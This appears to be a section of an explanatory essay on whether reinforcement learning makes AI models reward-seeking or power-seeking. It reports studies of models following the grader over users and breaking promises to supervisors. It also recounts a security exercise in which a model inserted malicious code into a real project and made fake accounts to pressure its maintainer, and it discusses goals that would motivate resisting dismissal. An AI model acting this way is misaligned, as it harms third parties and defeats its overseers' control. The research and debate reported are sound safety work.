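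Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, split evenly into ten kinds, and each kind has its own trick for scoring well. The model gets 100 chances to practise each trick, but would get only ten if there were 100 kinds. It could practise reward-seeking on all 1,000 tasks either way, so more variety favours reward-seeking over the tricks. *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

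However, doing what the user wants also works on every kind of task, and it scores worse than reward-seeking only where the grader is wrong. If the grader misjudged 50 of the 1,000 tasks, reward-seeking's advantage would come entirely from those 50, so better graders should reduce that advantage. They would not eliminate reward-seeking, because a model that sought reward from a perfect grader would score exactly as well as one that cared about the user, and training could not select between them based on score.

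### Whose side the model takes

Turner argues that training a model on reward does not necessarily make it want reward, just as a child praised for playing the piano may come to love the piano rather than the praise. It is hard to test whether a model wants reward, because models that do and models that do not usually behave the same way.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that work for their users by changing what a model believes. They used a language model to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and training manuals about what various authorities wanted, then trained two copies of the model under study on opposite versions. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The other version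 reversed these preferences. A model that works for its users should follow them in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader. If the first copy used double marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, that would be a shift of 40 percentage points towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short coding tasks, it identified the correct authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

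| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also found that teaching another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

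These effects are large, but Højmark and colleagues claim them only for the tasks they tested, most of which involved coding. The effect may also depend on how a developer trains a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

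A sceptic could fairly say that none of this looks like a lust for power, but a model could have either of two reasons to do whatever its grader rewards. It might want the reward for its own sake, as some pupils want good marks, or as a means to something else, as other pupils want good marks to get into medical school. Both kinds of model may behave the same way, and the method can't distinguish them, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. A model of the second kind might please its grader to avoid being retrained, and would stop once the grader no longer had power over it.

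Even a model that cares only about its score might come to want power, because controlling the grader could be the most reliable way to get high scores. Whether it would try this depends on how far ahead it looks. A model that wants only a high score on its current task could get one by cheating briefly, but one that wants high scores for as long as possible has a reason to take control of the grader and stop anyone from taking that control back.

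### Going too far to finish a task

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a routine security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

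Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found unsanctioned behaviour by one of OpenAI's models as well.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had done this. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially strong in Mythos 5.

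This resembles, on a small scale, what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. The model was trying to get one piece of data, and it sought access, accounts and influence over a stranger because they seemed likely to help. Nothing in its conduct suggests that it was trying to rule anyone or had any use for the fake accounts after the exercise, but knowing this would not have helped the software maintainer.

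Sceptics can argue that these attacks don't show a general desire for power, because AISI chose the permissive conditions in which they occurred. Developers had also trained the model to persist until it finished, and on this view the attacks were that trait taken too far. Boudry could compare the model to a terrier that digs up the neighbour's garden after a rabbit. If this reading is right, the remedy is better training and containment. There are signs that training can help, since newer Claude models attacked less often. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

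### How long a goal lasts

The sceptical reading seems right about the motive. A model with a drive for power would probably acquire access that no task required, or keep access after a task had ended. Neither breaking a promise to finish a piece of code nor attacking a software project to get one piece of data is evidence of such a drive. But this conduct does show that a system that did not evolve can deceive people and take what it has no right to when this helps it finish a job, which refutes the claim that only an evolved creature would do such things.

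It is harder to say what would happen if systems like these became far more capable, and people could no longer rely on them being too weak to do much harm. Much also depends on whether a system's goals end when its task does. A system whose goal is to get one piece of data by this evening has little use for power tomorrow. But companies would like to give AI systems work that lasts for years, such as running a factory or managing a pension fund. A system that must keep a pension fund growing until 2050 has a reason to make sure that it is still in charge of the fund in 2049. It may accept dismissal anyway, if its developers have succeeded in making it give people's right to dismiss it priority over the fund.
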